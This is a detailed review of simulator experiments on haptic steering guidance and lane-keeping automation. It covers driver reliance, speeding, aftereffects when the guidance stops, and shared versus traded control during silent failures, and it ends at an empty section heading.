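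In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate the driver's limits while the takeover is happening. Although the title refers to shared control, their experiment used traded control. A car driving itself at 100 km/h warned the driver 4 to 10 seconds before a work zone, and pressing the brake returned all control to the driver at once. Each of the 41 drivers did this 32 times.

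Sun and colleagues simulate a driver who misjudges distances, is especially wary of objects that approach fast, and acts after a delay. Their software estimates the size of each limitation from the real driver's last half second of steering and pedal movements, then predicts the next three seconds. They tested it on 200 takeovers that ended in a collision. It flagged 89.5% of the collisions at least half a second ahead and 58.5% at least two seconds ahead. A version without the human limitations flagged 41.5% at least half a second ahead and none at least two seconds ahead. Because every test case ended in a collision, the test could not measure how often the software raises false alarms.

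Wang and colleagues hope to run their model in a real car in a similar way. The car could then estimate how much torque its driver would be missing if the guidance stopped. Measuring the driver's torque on a steady bend would not be enough, because drivers who rely on the guidance to very different degrees apply almost the same torque there. The car would have to vary its guidance slightly and measure the resulting change in the driver's torque, which in the model is K_hg times the change in guidance.

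## Simulator experiments on driving while the guidance works

Drivers who let the guidance steer have more torque to make up when it stops, but simulator experiments have found that their driving is easier and steadier while it works. Most of these experiments compare the same people on the same road with and without guidance, and most fix the car's speed. Fixing the speed hides a drawback, because drivers who can choose their own speed tend to go faster with guidance.

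### Steadier steering with fewer looks at the road

In *Shared Control Between Human and Machine* (2004), Griffiths and Gillespie asked 11 people to steer a simulated car at 25 km/h along the centre line of a winding road, with 30 cylinders on the line. A controller aimed the front wheels at a point on the line 10 m ahead, and a motor pulled the steering wheel towards the matching angle with a torque of at most 0.82 N·m. The controller had no data on the cylinders, so the drivers had to steer round each one against a gentle pull.

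In one pair of five-minute drives, the screen stayed blank unless drivers pressed a key, which showed them the road for one second. They needed to see the road 57% of the time without guidance and 40% with it, a 29% drop. They still wandered 34% less around the line with guidance.

Griffiths and Gillespie gave a fuller account of the same 11 drivers in *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface* (2005). It covers drives with a full view, drives with glimpses, and drives in which they also had to identify which of three loudspeakers had played a tone. The table shows the typical distance from the line (root mean square) and the number of cylinders hit out of 330, which is calculated from the percentages in the paper.

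| Drive | Distance from line without guidance (m) | Distance with guidance (m) | Cylinders hit without guidance | Cylinders hit with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full view | 0.68 | 0.47 | 2 | 10 |
| One-second glimpses | 1.41 | 0.83 | 6 | 21 |
| Locating tones | 0.82 | 0.50 | 12 | 15 |

Guidance cut the distance from the line by 30% to 41%, but drivers hit more cylinders with it in all three cases. The increase was statistically significant except in the drives with tones. The two results come from different stretches of road, because Griffiths and Gillespie excluded the three seconds around each cylinder, about a third of the drive in total, from the distance measure.

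The guidance steered straight at the cylinders, so a driver who did nothing would have hit all 30. That explains some of the extra collisions, but drivers may also have paid less attention. In the drives with glimpses, drivers did not ask to see the road more often just before a cylinder. The experiment cannot separate the two causes, and both would be present if a real lane-centring system failed to detect an obstacle in the lane.

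Drivers responded to the tones 18 milliseconds sooner with guidance (545 versus 564 milliseconds), which Griffiths and Gillespie interpret as a sign of spare attention. Responses were no faster with guidance near the cylinders, where the driver's steering conflicted with the motor's, so the benefit came only between them.

It is harder to tell whether the 29% fall in looking at the road is a benefit. Drivers who need to look at the road less can use the time to check mirrors or read a message, but this experiment offered neither option, so it does not show which they would choose.

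### How much help is enough

Mulder, Abbink and Boer (2012), in *Sharing control with haptics*, had 42 people of varying age and experience drive through curves, and also ran the controller with nobody steering. With guidance, people reversed the steering wheel 16% less often than in manual driving, and their peak lateral error was 11% lower. The controller alone cut the peak error by 35%.

Drivers who shared the wheel with the controller got about a third of the improvement it achieved alone. Mulder and colleagues defend sharing because it keeps the driver involved. But a driver who judges the system by how well the car holds its lane has a good reason to stop steering.

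Stronger guidance makes the car behave more as the controller would, but drivers do not necessarily benefit. In *Analysis of Human-Machine Cooperation When Driving*, Mars, Deroo and Hoc (2014) compared five guidance settings with no guidance, in clear conditions, in fog and with the view blanked out at times. They judged cooperation by steering reversals, steering effort and the car's average position in the lane. Relatively weak guidance worked best. Stronger guidance did not improve steering further, reduce the need to look at the road or make people like the system more, although Mars and colleagues thought it might be preferable in poor visibility.

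That seems to conflict with Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015), who say in the introduction to their experiment on sudden shutdown that improvements in lane keeping and workload are generally larger with higher torques. Both may be right if extra torque keeps the car closer to the centre but also makes the driver push against it more. This is difficult to settle because, as Petermeijer, Abbink and colleagues (2015) found in *The effect of haptic support systems on driver performance*, studies differ so much in their equipment and settings that their results are hard to compare.

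### Fog, tiredness and a limited view

In *The effect of haptic guidance on driver steering performance during curve negotiation*, 12 people drove with weak, strong or no guidance while seeing the whole road or only the near, middle or far part of it. When they could see only the near part, strong guidance led them to start turning earlier. The paper concludes that drivers tended to rely on guidance to steer better when their view was limited. But when the view was limited, strong guidance also shortened the average time to line crossing, which normally means a smaller safety margin.

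Zhao, Chevrel and colleagues (2022), in *Driving with a Haptic Guidance System in Degraded Visibility Conditions*, found that haptic guidance steadied the car's position about as much in thick fog as without it. Fifteen people drove a road with bends of 50 to 200 m radius at 64 km/h, with and without the fog. The guidance was strong enough to do about half the steering, but if the driver did nothing, the car would eventually have left the lane in a curve.

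Fog alone also made the car's position steadier, because drivers responded with more small corrections. Guidance steadied the car with fewer corrections and reduced how much drivers cut corners. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their result differs from that of Mars and colleagues because they used another type of controller or a more demanding road. Mars worked on both experiments, so a difference in outlook between laboratories probably does not explain the disagreement.

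Tired drivers can see the road but attend to it less. In a 2017 experiment at the University of Tokyo, guidance made up for the lane keeping that drivers lost as their visual attention declined. Their attention to the road also rose, apparently because of the torque on the wheel. If that holds on longer drives, guidance does not always make people less watchful.

### Signs of reliance before anything fails

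The clearest sign of reliance is that drivers steer with less effort, which in the fog experiment fell to about half of what it was without guidance. This matches both the share that Zhao and colleagues gave the controller and the guess used in the earlier drift calculation. In the gentlest of these bends, a car 1.8 m wide that lost half its steering would reach the edge of its 3.5 m lane in about a second and a half.

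Wang, Suga and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Fixed and sEMG-Based Adaptive Shared Steering Control*, also looked for signs of reliance in drivers' forearm muscles. An armband recorded the muscles' activity, which indicates how tightly drivers held the wheel. Eighteen people made double lane changes at 50 km/h, moving out of their lane and back into it. In half the trials they also had to keep adding up numbers read aloud every three seconds. One version of the guidance had a fixed strength, and another adapted to the driver's grip.

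With fixed guidance, the drivers' torque fell from 1.03 to 0.73 N·m when they were attentive and from 1.03 to 0.72 N·m when they were distracted. Distraction made almost no difference to the size of the drop.

However, grip-related muscle activity in distracted drivers dropped from 6.9% of its maximum without guidance to 6.3% with it, and they finished the manoeuvre in 8.1 seconds instead of 8.7. Wang, Suga and colleagues infer that distracted drivers loosened their hold and let the motor move the car across. The drop in muscle activity is weak evidence because it missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (it reached only p < 0.1) and the standard deviation between drivers was about 4 percentage points.

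The distraction may also have been too mild. Without guidance, drivers ended the first lane change 0.43 m from the centre of the new lane whether or not they were adding numbers. Fixed guidance reduced this distance to 0.35 m for attentive drivers and 0.36 m for distracted ones, but it made no significant difference to the return lane change.

Driver torque is an imperfect sign of reliance because it also depends on speed and on conflict between driver and motor. In some experiments, people put more effort into steering with guidance than without it.

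Average results also don't show how much drivers differ. In the experiment by Griffiths and Gillespie, guidance made drivers' lane keeping more alike, and the standard deviation between drivers fell from 0.39 to 0.23 m in the drives with a full view. However, drivers differed more in avoiding cylinders when they had guidance in the drives with glimpses.

### Driving faster

In *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* (Melman, de Winter and Abbink, 2017), drivers chose their own speed. Twenty-four people drove a 1.8 m wide car along a 13.9 km lane marked out with cones. The lane was 2.2 m wide, which left 20 cm on each side of the car, and a red dot appeared on the screen whenever they hit a cone. They were told to drive as they normally would and to hit as few cones as possible. Before each condition, they practised for 10.5 km.

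Each person drove manually, with continuous guidance, with bandwidth guidance, and with continuous guidance that faded out at high speed. Drivers rated their own workload on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Manual | Continuous | Continuous, fading at speed | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed (km/h) | 105.7 | 113.3 | 106.4 | 108.3 |
| Average lateral error (m) | 0.087 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.086 |
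| Time outside the cones (%) | 7.2 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Median time to line crossing (s) | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Workload | 48 | 33 | 33 | 42 |

Continuous guidance reduced the average lateral error by only 13 mm compared with manual driving, while drivers went more than 7 km/h faster. Lateral error understates the gain, because drivers also spent less than half as much time outside the cones. Their time to line crossing was longer too, even at the higher speed.

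Melman and colleagues object to the extra speed, even though the margin grew, because the margin depends on the guidance. When the guidance fails or meets a situation it cannot handle, the driver loses the margin while still driving at the higher speed.

The drift formula from the previous section shows the effect of speed alone. On a bend of 500 m radius, with half the steering missing and 0.9 m to spare, the car reaches the line after 1.45 seconds at 105.7 km/h and 1.35 seconds at 113.3 km/h. That difference is small, but after one second the faster car has drifted 0.50 m instead of 0.43 m and is moving outwards 15% faster. If it leaves the road, any collision is also more severe.

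Some drivers sped up far more than the average. Under continuous guidance, drivers spent on average 24% of the time above 125 km/h, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, so some hardly ever went that fast and others did for much of the drive. Neither annual mileage nor self-reported traffic violations predicted speed well.

The road ended in a sharp bend that a car could take at about 125 km/h at most. The four conditions did not differ significantly there, but the two largest errors, 1.4 m and 0.6 m, came from two drivers with continuous guidance. One of them entered the bend at 135 km/h, the fastest entry in the experiment. Two drivers out of 24 are too few to establish a pattern.

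The speed increase also made reliance harder to measure. Drivers applied almost the same torque with continuous guidance (0.76 N·m) as without it (0.75 N·m), although the motor added 0.21 N·m on average. Steering takes more torque at higher speed, and in manual driving, the drivers who went faster also applied more torque, with few exceptions. Drivers may therefore have used the effort they saved to go faster.

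In an earlier experiment, Mars and colleagues found no significant difference in speed between 12 people with guidance and 12 without. Melman and colleagues suspect the groups were too small to show a difference, since people differ widely in how fast they drive. The narrow lane and red dots in their own experiment also made the benefit of the guidance unusually obvious. Drivers on an ordinary road might notice it less and speed up less.

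### Two ways to prevent the speeding

In the fading version, the guidance works at full strength up to 125 km/h, then weakens linearly to zero at 130 km/h. Drivers with this version averaged 106.4 km/h, close to the average for manual driving, and kept all the benefits of continuous guidance.

The drivers rarely felt the guidance fade. The group stayed below 125 km/h for about 95% of the time, and 14 of the 24 never went faster. But all of them had felt the guidance disappear during practice, and many seem to have stayed below that speed to avoid losing it. The experiment does not show whether they did so deliberately or out of habit.

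The fading version removes the torque at the speeds where its absence matters most. Unlike a sudden failure, it does so gradually and at a speed the driver knows in advance. Melman and colleagues themselves question whether leaving fast drivers without help would be legally and ethically acceptable on real roads.

The bandwidth version applied no torque until the predicted lateral error reached 0.2 m, then kept applying it until the error fell below 0.1 m. It was off 84% of the time. Drivers averaged 108.3 km/h, which was neither significantly faster than manual driving nor significantly slower than continuous guidance, so the evidence that bandwidth guidance prevents speeding is weaker than the evidence that fading does.

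Bandwidth guidance also lost most of the comfort benefit. Drivers spent much less time outside the cones than in manual driving, but their average lateral error was the same and their workload was not significantly lower. They liked it slightly less than the other two versions, though the difference could be due to chance.

### What the simulators leave out

All these drives were short. Griffiths and Gillespie's lasted five minutes, Zhao's ten, and Melman's participants spent about 13 minutes with each system, including practice. Trust in driver assistance can take weeks or months to develop, and Melman and colleagues think the speed difference might grow over that time. It could also shrink as the novelty wears off.

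The volunteers were mostly young, with an average age of 23.5 in the lane-change experiment, 28 in the speed experiment and about 30 in the other two with reported ages. Sixteen of the 18 people in the lane-change experiment were men. Many of Melman's participants came from a technical university, so they probably understood the system better than most drivers. The 42 people in the experiment by Mulder and colleagues were more varied.

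Absolute speeds and errors from a simulator are poor predictions for a road, where drivers can be hurt. Melman's participants averaged over 100 km/h in a lane 40 cm wider than the car, which few people would do between concrete barriers. Melman and colleagues attribute this partly to the absence of other traffic and the low sense of risk. Differences between conditions may carry over to the road better than absolute values. Melman and colleagues cite a comparison of several simulators with a real car. How much drivers wandered varied from one to another, but a distracting task changed it to a similar degree in each.

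The instructions also ruled out some of the ways people might rely on guidance. Melman and colleagues told drivers to keep both hands at ten to two, and Wang, Suga and colleagues trained theirs to do the same. Drivers could not rest one hand in their lap, pick up a phone or look out of the side window when the guidance seemed to be working well.

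## Simulator experiments in which the guidance suddenly stops

Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter measured how much guidance helped drivers and how much losing it hindered the same drivers. They switched the torque off without warning just before a bend, then compared the drivers' steering there with their steering round an identical bend a few minutes earlier.

### Cutting the torque before a bend

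Thirty-two licensed drivers, 26 men and 6 women with an average age of 26, drove in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. Each drove the same 12.2 km road five times. The road had a single lane 3.6 m wide, no traffic, and bends with radii of 500, 750 and 1,500 m. The simulator held the speed at 100 km/h, so drivers could not slow down when something went wrong.

One of the five drives was manual. Two had continuous guidance that corrected the error predicted one second ahead, once at normal strength and once with twice the torque for the same error. The other two had bandwidth guidance, which came on when the predicted lateral error reached 0.5 m. One version stopped as soon as the error fell below 0.5 m, and the other stayed on until it fell below 0.1 m. The order of the drives varied from person to person.

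As a second task, drivers clicked a mouse button fixed to the steering wheel whenever they saw a red square, which appeared somewhere in the scene every four to eight seconds. They had to keep a finger of their right hand on the button throughout, which limited how they could hold the wheel.

Petermeijer and colleagues switched off the guidance torque 10.7 km into each assisted drive, 41 m before a right-hand bend with a radius of 750 m, and left it off. Drivers had read beforehand that the system was not fully reliable and might shut down. The comparison bend had the same shape and was 1.5 km into the drive. At both bends, the researchers analysed 389 m of road, which the car covered in 14 seconds.

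The guidance stopped 41 m before the bend, which is about 1.5 seconds at 100 km/h. It looked only one second ahead, so it had not yet begun to steer for the bend. A driver relying on it lost little torque then, but had to notice as the road began to turn that the steering wheel was not turning with it. If the guidance had stopped halfway round the bend, the torque would have disappeared all at once, and the Delft experiment does not show how drivers would have coped.

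### Larger errors than without guidance

The table gives averages across the 32 drivers for the two bends. The guidance was working in the earlier bend and had just stopped in the later one. The manual drive had no guidance in either bend.

| Condition | Largest lateral error, earlier bend (m) | Largest lateral error, later bend (m) | Shortest time to line crossing, earlier bend (s) | Shortest time to line crossing, later bend (s) |
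|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.444 | 0.458 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Continuous | 0.337 | 0.563 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Continuous, double gain | 0.265 | 0.681 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| Bandwidth, stops below 0.5 m | 0.420 | 0.461 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Bandwidth, stops below 0.1 m | 0.367 | 0.476 | 5.0 | 5.2 |

Manual drivers made nearly the same error in both bends, so tiredness and the position of the bend in the drive do not explain the changes in the other rows. With stronger continuous guidance, drivers made smaller errors while it worked and larger errors once it stopped.

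With double gain, the largest error rose by 0.42 m when the guidance stopped. The first 0.19 m of that rise only brought drivers back to their error in manual driving, and the failure added the other 0.22 m. At normal gain, the failure added 0.11 m. Only the double-gain drivers did significantly worse than in manual driving, so the increase at normal gain could be due to chance.

These are averages, and drivers differed more after the cut than before it. With double gain, the standard deviation of the largest error was 0.27 m, compared with 0.15 m in manual driving. A driver one standard deviation worse than average strayed 0.95 m. If the simulated car was 1.8 m wide, that would have put its side just over the line.

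The errors fit the drift formula reasonably well. A driver who was supplying half the steering for this bend and noticed the failure one second into the bend would have drifted 0.26 m by then, as calculated earlier. If the driver then oversteered by as much as the steering had fallen short, the car would stop drifting after another second, 0.51 m from where it started. The observed averages of 0.56 and 0.68 m are a little higher, but they also include the ordinary wandering that gave manual drivers an error of 0.46 m.

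Drivers recovered abruptly. With double gain, they turned the wheel at an average of 2.0 degrees per second in the earlier bend and 5.1 after the guidance stopped, compared with 3.5 in manual driving. Differences between drivers were largest near the start of the bend. Petermeijer and colleagues describe the aftereffects as short-lived.

In these simulator experiments, "aftereffect" has a broader meaning than in the reaching experiments: any change in steering after the torque stops, whether the driver had adapted to it or had only loosened their grip. The measurements cover only the first bend after the cut, so they cannot show whether the driver made the same error at the next bend, which would point to adaptation.

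The errors were probably smaller than they would be in a real failure, because the drivers had been warned and each went through four shutdowns, always at the same place on the road. Petermeijer and colleagues expected that nobody could recognise the place, because the road had no landmarks. They also found no significant change in the errors after the shutdown from the first drive to the fifth, which is evidence against drivers having learned to expect it. But that check pooled all five conditions, and three of them had no aftereffect for learning to reduce.

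Other features may have made the errors larger. The simulator did not move, so drivers could not feel the sideways force fall as the car ran wide, as they would in a real car. They also had to hold a mouse button and had no brake.

### Why bandwidth guidance left no aftereffect

After the guidance stopped, drivers with either kind of bandwidth guidance steered about as well as in the manual drive. With the version that pulled until the error fell below 0.1 m, the error rose from 0.367 to 0.476 m, but this rise only cancelled the benefit of the guidance.

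This is a weaker test than it appears. With the first version, drivers were more than 0.5 m from the lane centre only 2.8% of the time, so in most drives the motor was applying no torque when it failed. The experiment shows that people do not come to depend on a torque they seldom feel, but it provides little evidence about a failure while bandwidth guidance is pulling a drifting car back, which is when the driver needs the guidance.

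Most drivers did not notice that the bandwidth guidance had stopped. With continuous guidance, they usually said after the drive that they had noticed. Petermeijer and colleagues point out that a driver with bandwidth guidance would probably be slower to recognise a faulty sensor too. Such a driver could believe for a long time that the car would correct the next drift.

Before the guidance was cut off, the bandwidth version prevented the largest errors as well as the continuous version did. Over those 10.7 km, drivers' largest error averaged 0.77 m in manual driving and between 0.55 and 0.60 m in all four assisted drives. Continuous guidance was better on measures of ordinary steering, such as average lateral error. Drivers also rated it more pleasant than the simpler bandwidth version, which some called annoying and hard to interpret.

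### Drivers who had resisted the guidance

Drivers used the continuous guidance in very different ways. In manual driving, they all applied almost the same average torque (mean 0.64 N·m, standard deviation 0.008 N·m). With double gain, the mean rose to 0.93 N·m and the standard deviation to 0.39 N·m. Some drivers resisted the motor, and others almost let go of the wheel.

Letting go was reasonable, because the double-gain guidance alone would have kept the car an average of 0.16 m from the lane centre, compared with 0.23 m for the average driver steering without guidance. Some participants complained that the double-gain guidance was so forceful that it left them little to do. Drivers who resisted it had to do more work than in manual driving, but on average participants rated their workload lowest with double gain.

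The torque drivers applied to the wheel before the cut predicted where the car went afterwards. Petermeijer and colleagues averaged each driver's torque over the last 159 m with guidance, on the straight before the bend. They compared this with the car's furthest position from the lane centre in the three seconds after the cut, counting right as positive. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.58 at normal gain and 0.54 at double gain. It was not significant in manual driving or with bandwidth guidance.

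The harder drivers had been pushing, the further right the car went, towards the inside of the bend. Drivers who had applied little torque tended to go towards the outside, as one would expect of people who had let the guidance steer.

The torque balance suggests why resisting the guidance causes an error when it stops. Suppose a driver wants to cut a right-hand corner and pushes the wheel to the right with 2 N·m while the guidance pulls back towards the lane centre with 1 N·m. The net torque is 1 N·m to the right, which turns the wheel as the driver intends. When the motor stops, the full 2 N·m acts on the wheel, and the car goes further inside than the driver intended. Petermeijer and colleagues mention that drivers who want to hug the inside of a curve commonly conflict with the guidance. However, they tested only a right-hand bend, so their data cannot separate a pull towards the inside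 from a pull to the right.

The driver model by Wang and colleagues does not reproduce this error, because its low-reliance driver stops cancelling the guidance torque almost as soon as that torque disappears. Real drivers who opposed the guidance seem to have kept pushing for longer. Conflict torque is therefore a second source of error after a failure, and discouraging reliance by making drivers work against the motor would not remove it.

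Petermeijer and colleagues suggest that a car could use the driver's grip to predict who will be susceptible to aftereffects. Their correlation supports a narrower claim, because it relates torque to the side on which the car strayed, and a car can stray far to either side. Drivers at both ends of the torque scale may be at risk, while those in the middle may be least affected.

### Whether one failure outweighs the benefit

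After the guidance stopped, drivers with double gain on average never came closer than 3.7 seconds to leaving the lane. Earlier in the drive, manual drivers and those with bandwidth guidance had come within about 2.5 seconds of it. Petermeijer and colleagues took these times to line crossing to suggest that the aftereffects are less dangerous than driving without continuous guidance.

But the 3.7 seconds is the shortest margin in a 14-second stretch, while the 2.5 seconds is the shortest in the 386 seconds before the cut. A driver has far more chances to come close to the line in a period almost 28 times as long, and that period also included bends with a radius of 500 m, which are tighter than the one after the cut. Over the same 14 seconds of the bend where the guidance failed, the shortest margin for manual drivers was 5.2 seconds, 1.5 seconds longer than for double-gain drivers.

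A driver who used double-gain guidance for the whole road and had one failure probably still kept more margin at their worst moment than a manual driver. With this guidance, the shortest time to line crossing averaged 3.6 seconds in the six and a half minutes before the cut and about the same in the 14 seconds after it. For manual drivers, it averaged 2.4 seconds. The comparison depends on failures being rare and happening in bends as gentle as this one. It is also based on averages, and the drivers most likely to crash are the ones furthest from the average.

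### Longer practice

Seven minutes with each system is too short to show how regular use affects a driver. Mars, Deroo and Charron (2014), in *Driver adaptation to haptic shared control of the steering wheel*, compared two groups who practised in a simulator over a longer period, one with haptic guidance and one without. Both groups then drove a final trial with guidance that failed partway through.

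During practice, both groups' driving and the way they monitored their own performance developed similarly. Mars and colleagues infer that drivers adjusted quickly to the feel of the guided wheel and changed their behaviour little after that. But those who had used the guidance repeatedly had difficulty compensating when it failed. The proposed reason is that repeated use had consolidated the drivers' internal model of the steering, the nervous system's prediction of how the wheel will respond.

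The design separates the effect of losing the torque from the effect of practising with it, which the Delft experiment could not do. Both groups had guidance in the final trial and lost it when the system failed, but they differed in how long they had practised with it. The difficulty therefore seems to come at least partly from learning, and not just from the missing torque. The risk could also grow with use while lane keeping looks no different, so an engineer who watched only how well people drove with the system would miss it.

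A longer American experiment found that changes in drivers' behaviour persisted after they stopped using a lane-keeping system. Miller (2018), in *Behavioral Adaptations of Drivers to Autonomous Systems*, had 48 people drive a simulator eight times over three days, for about 20 minutes each time. Thirty had the system in the middle four drives, and the other 18 steered manually throughout. The system followed the lane centre by itself, and pushed on the wheel if a driver who was steering crossed the lane boundary. In all but the first and last drives, everyone also used a touchscreen, for example to find a song or dial a number.

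Drive 2, before the lane keeping, and drive 7, after it, were both manual with touchscreen tasks. Based on the coefficients of Miller's fitted model, the standard deviation of lane position was about 16% higher in drive 7 than in drive 2 for people who had used the system, and about 9% lower for the manual group. In drive 8, which had no touchscreen tasks, it was roughly back to its drive 1 level for people who had used the system and about 13% lower than in drive 1 for the manual group.

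The difference between the groups in drive 8 seems to reflect a lack of practice among the people who had used the system. The manual group had spent 80 more minutes steering this simulator, and its improvement accounts for almost all of the difference. Drive 7 is harder to explain by lack of practice, because the people who had used the system performed worse than they themselves had earlier.

One cause may be that they looked away from the road for longer. Their glances at the touchscreen averaged 1.54 seconds before they used the lane keeping and 1.90 seconds after it was gone, whereas the manual group's stayed at 1.50. At the 50 mph speed limit, a car travels about 8 m in the extra time. Driving deteriorated most among the people who reported the most trust in the system, though Miller found that they also had riskier driving habits in general.

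These drivers knew the system would be off and had a ten-minute break before drive 7, so surprise cannot explain what happened. The system also required less of the driver than haptic guidance does. The experiment is therefore better evidence about habits of attention than about the sudden loss of a torque, but a driver whose guidance fails during a long glance at a screen would have both problems.

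### Drivers who can slow down, and guidance that misleads them

The Delft simulator fixed the speed, but Shen (2016), in *Quantifying Drivers' Responses to Failures of Semi-autonomous Vehicle Systems*, let half the drivers control their own. The other half had adaptive cruise control as well as lane keeping. The 36 participants, aged 18 to 25, drove for 15 minutes with a lane-keeping system that failed once on a straight road, once on a curve and once in traffic, with two beeps each time. Drivers who controlled their own speed changed it as soon as the steering failed.

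Of the 18 drivers who controlled their own speed, 17 lifted their foot off the accelerator before they took hold of the steering. The 18 drivers using cruise control, 15 of whom had not been holding the wheel, reacted significantly later and strayed further from the lane centre. Shen suggests that slowing down partly explains the first group's smaller deviation, since cruise control kept the second group's cars at 65 mph.

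Drivers in Petermeijer's Delft experiment could not slow down by lifting off the accelerator when the haptic guidance stopped, so their errors may be larger than they would be on a road where people can. Lifting off is an easy way to gain time, because sideways drift in a bend grows with the square of the speed. Drivers who also use adaptive cruise control, as many owners of lane-centring systems do, are closer to the Delft conditions.

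When guidance malfunctions instead of stopping, drivers may have to steer against it. In *Correct and faulty driver support from shared haptic control during evasive maneuvers*, Mulder and Abbink (2011) gave drivers guidance around obstacles when they were 1.4 seconds from hitting them. Drivers hit 21.2% of the obstacles without guidance, 15.2% with working guidance, and 64.7% when the guidance malfunctioned and they had to override it. Fully automatic steering with the same fault would have hit every obstacle.

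Drivers with their hands on the wheel avoided about a third of the collisions that the faulty automation would have caused, but they did three times worse than drivers who had no help. The time they spent in the opposite lane did not change significantly, which suggests that those who overrode the system did not overshoot much. These rates do not predict how drivers would do in lane keeping, because an obstacle 1.4 seconds away leaves almost no time to notice that the guidance is wrong, while a misread bend usually unfolds more slowly. They do show that wrong guidance can do a great deal of harm even if correct guidance helps only a little.

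### Losing the power steering

The electric motor that assists steering in most modern cars can also fail, and that failure resembles the loss of haptic guidance in some ways. Power steering adds to the driver's torque but has no target path, so a driver who loses it still knows where to steer but has to push harder. When haptic guidance stops, the driver also has to take over the system's share of choosing the path.

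Deborne, Barthou and colleagues (2008), in *Simulation Study of Driver Stress and Performance*, tested a sudden loss of steering assistance with ten Renault employees aged 23 to 28 in a moving simulator. They drove at 70 km/h round a bend with a radius of 100 m while looking out for a cyclist hidden beside parked trucks. The drivers had not been told that the steering might change, and in the fourth of five drives the torque needed to hold the wheel jumped from 3 to 6 N·m in the bend.

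All ten drivers stayed in their lane. The wheel turned back by 9.5 degrees on average, and the car moved towards the left of the lane. Deborne and colleagues thought the drivers chose to keep away from the road edge, although the wheel's movement could also have caused the shift. The worst-affected driver's car moved by about 1 m, and the time to line crossing dropped from 1.28 to 0.6 seconds, then recovered within two seconds.

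By the drift formula, losing half the steering for a full second at that speed and radius would move the car 0.94 m sideways, enough to put a car 1.8 m wide over the line in most lanes. Nobody crossed the line, so the drivers' arms must have resisted the wheel within a fraction of a second, probably by stiffening before the drivers had worked out what was happening. They had been steering the whole way round and were already holding the wheel at the right angle. Someone who has been letting the guidance steer is not holding the wheel at any particular angle, so their arms would resist a change in angle less.

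The drivers still reported more stress when the power steering failed, and they were more likely to miss the cyclist. All of them felt the wheel grow heavier, but only one worked out that the power steering had failed, and that driver had experienced the same failure before in a real car. Because the study had only ten drivers, these results are better read as tendencies than as precise measurements.

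Engineers can study a sudden loss of power steering without modelling the driver in much detail. Vishweshwara, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Sudden Loss of Steering Assist Simulation Methodology Development and Validation*, tested several vehicles that lost power steering while cornering. They built a simulation that predicts how the car behaves and how much effort it takes to return the car to its path, deliberately leaving out uncertainty about the driver. This method would be of limited use for haptic guidance, because the Delft drivers who lost the same torque in the same bend ended up on opposite sides of the lane.

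## Shared and traded control compared when the automation fails silently

In *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth* (Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter, 2015), drivers whose strong haptic guidance was switched off before a bend strayed further from the lane centre than people who had been steering unaided. Another alternative to haptic guidance is traded control, in which the same camera, software and motor do all the steering while the driver only supervises. In a handful of simulator studies comparing the two, drivers who shared the steering mostly coped better with a failure than drivers who supervised.

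### Steering towards a motorcyclist

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. "Meaningful human control" is the principle that people should stay in control of automated systems and responsible for what the systems do. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 wore a virtual reality headset and steered a simulated car with a motorised wheel. The car's speed was fixed at 50 km/h. They had to overtake slower vehicles on a two-lane country road by moving into the opposite lane through gaps in oncoming traffic.

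In both modes, the same controller followed a path recorded in advance. Under shared control, the driver and motor turned the wheel together throughout. Under traded control, the motor stopped steering as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 N·m of torque. The motor gradually took over again once the driver had stayed below that torque for more than a second. Each driver drove once by hand and then eight times with automation, four times in each mode, in random order.

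In every automated drive, the recorded path led into a motorcyclist at one point, as though the car had failed to detect them. Drivers got no warning and had to steer away to avoid a collision. In this kind of failure, the guidance keeps working but steers to the wrong place. George and colleagues varied the motorcyclist's position from drive to drive, but they had told drivers that the automation might cause collisions and that they would have to intervene.

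The table gives the main results. George and colleagues scaled each measure, so the differences are in standard deviations. Time to collision is the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if they kept moving as they were.

| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control | Difference (standard deviations) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time after the failure | Shorter | 1.33 | < 0.001 |
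| Shortest time to collision | Longer | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Driver's peak torque | Lower | 0.57 | < 0.001 |
| Number of interventions | Higher | 1.37 | < 0.001 |
| Conflict torque | No clear difference | 0.10 | 0.42 |

Reaction time was defined slightly differently in the two modes. In both, it began when the motor started to turn the wheel towards the motorcyclist. Under shared control it ended when driver and motor were pushing against each other, and under traded control it ended when the driver's torque switched the motor off. Some of the large difference in reaction time may come from these definitions. Time to collision does not depend on them, and by that measure the advantage of shared control was only about a quarter as large.

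The number of interventions has a similar problem. Under shared control, every new push against the motor counted as an intervention, whereas under traded control a driver who had switched the motor off could steer through a whole overtaking manoeuvre without adding to the count. George and colleagues take the higher number under shared control as a sign that sharing keeps drivers engaged, but it may be higher only because the motor stays on.

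The lower peak torque under shared control is more surprising, because a driver has to overpower shared guidance that steers towards a motorcyclist, while a driver under traded control can switch the motor off with a light touch. One possible explanation is that drivers under traded control reacted later and had to swerve harder. Four participants also complained about the effort of readjusting after an abrupt takeover. But George and colleagues took the peak over the whole drive, so in some drives it may have come from ordinary overtaking rather than the swerve.

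Participants felt more in control under shared control than under traded control and had a stronger sense of working together with the car, although they felt about equally responsible in both modes. Across both modes, people reported more control in the drives in which they had reacted more slowly, the opposite of what George and colleagues had predicted. A driver's sense of control is therefore a poor guide to how ready that driver is for a failure.

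George and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence for a method of evaluation and do not claim that the results apply to drivers in general. The few participants were all students and researchers from one university, and the traded control lacked the warnings that a production car would give. However, with eight failures in about 14 minutes of driving, participants had little time to grow inattentive, which is supposed to be the main problem for drivers who supervise automation. The experiment may therefore understate the difference that would appear after months of use.

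### Five drivers off the road

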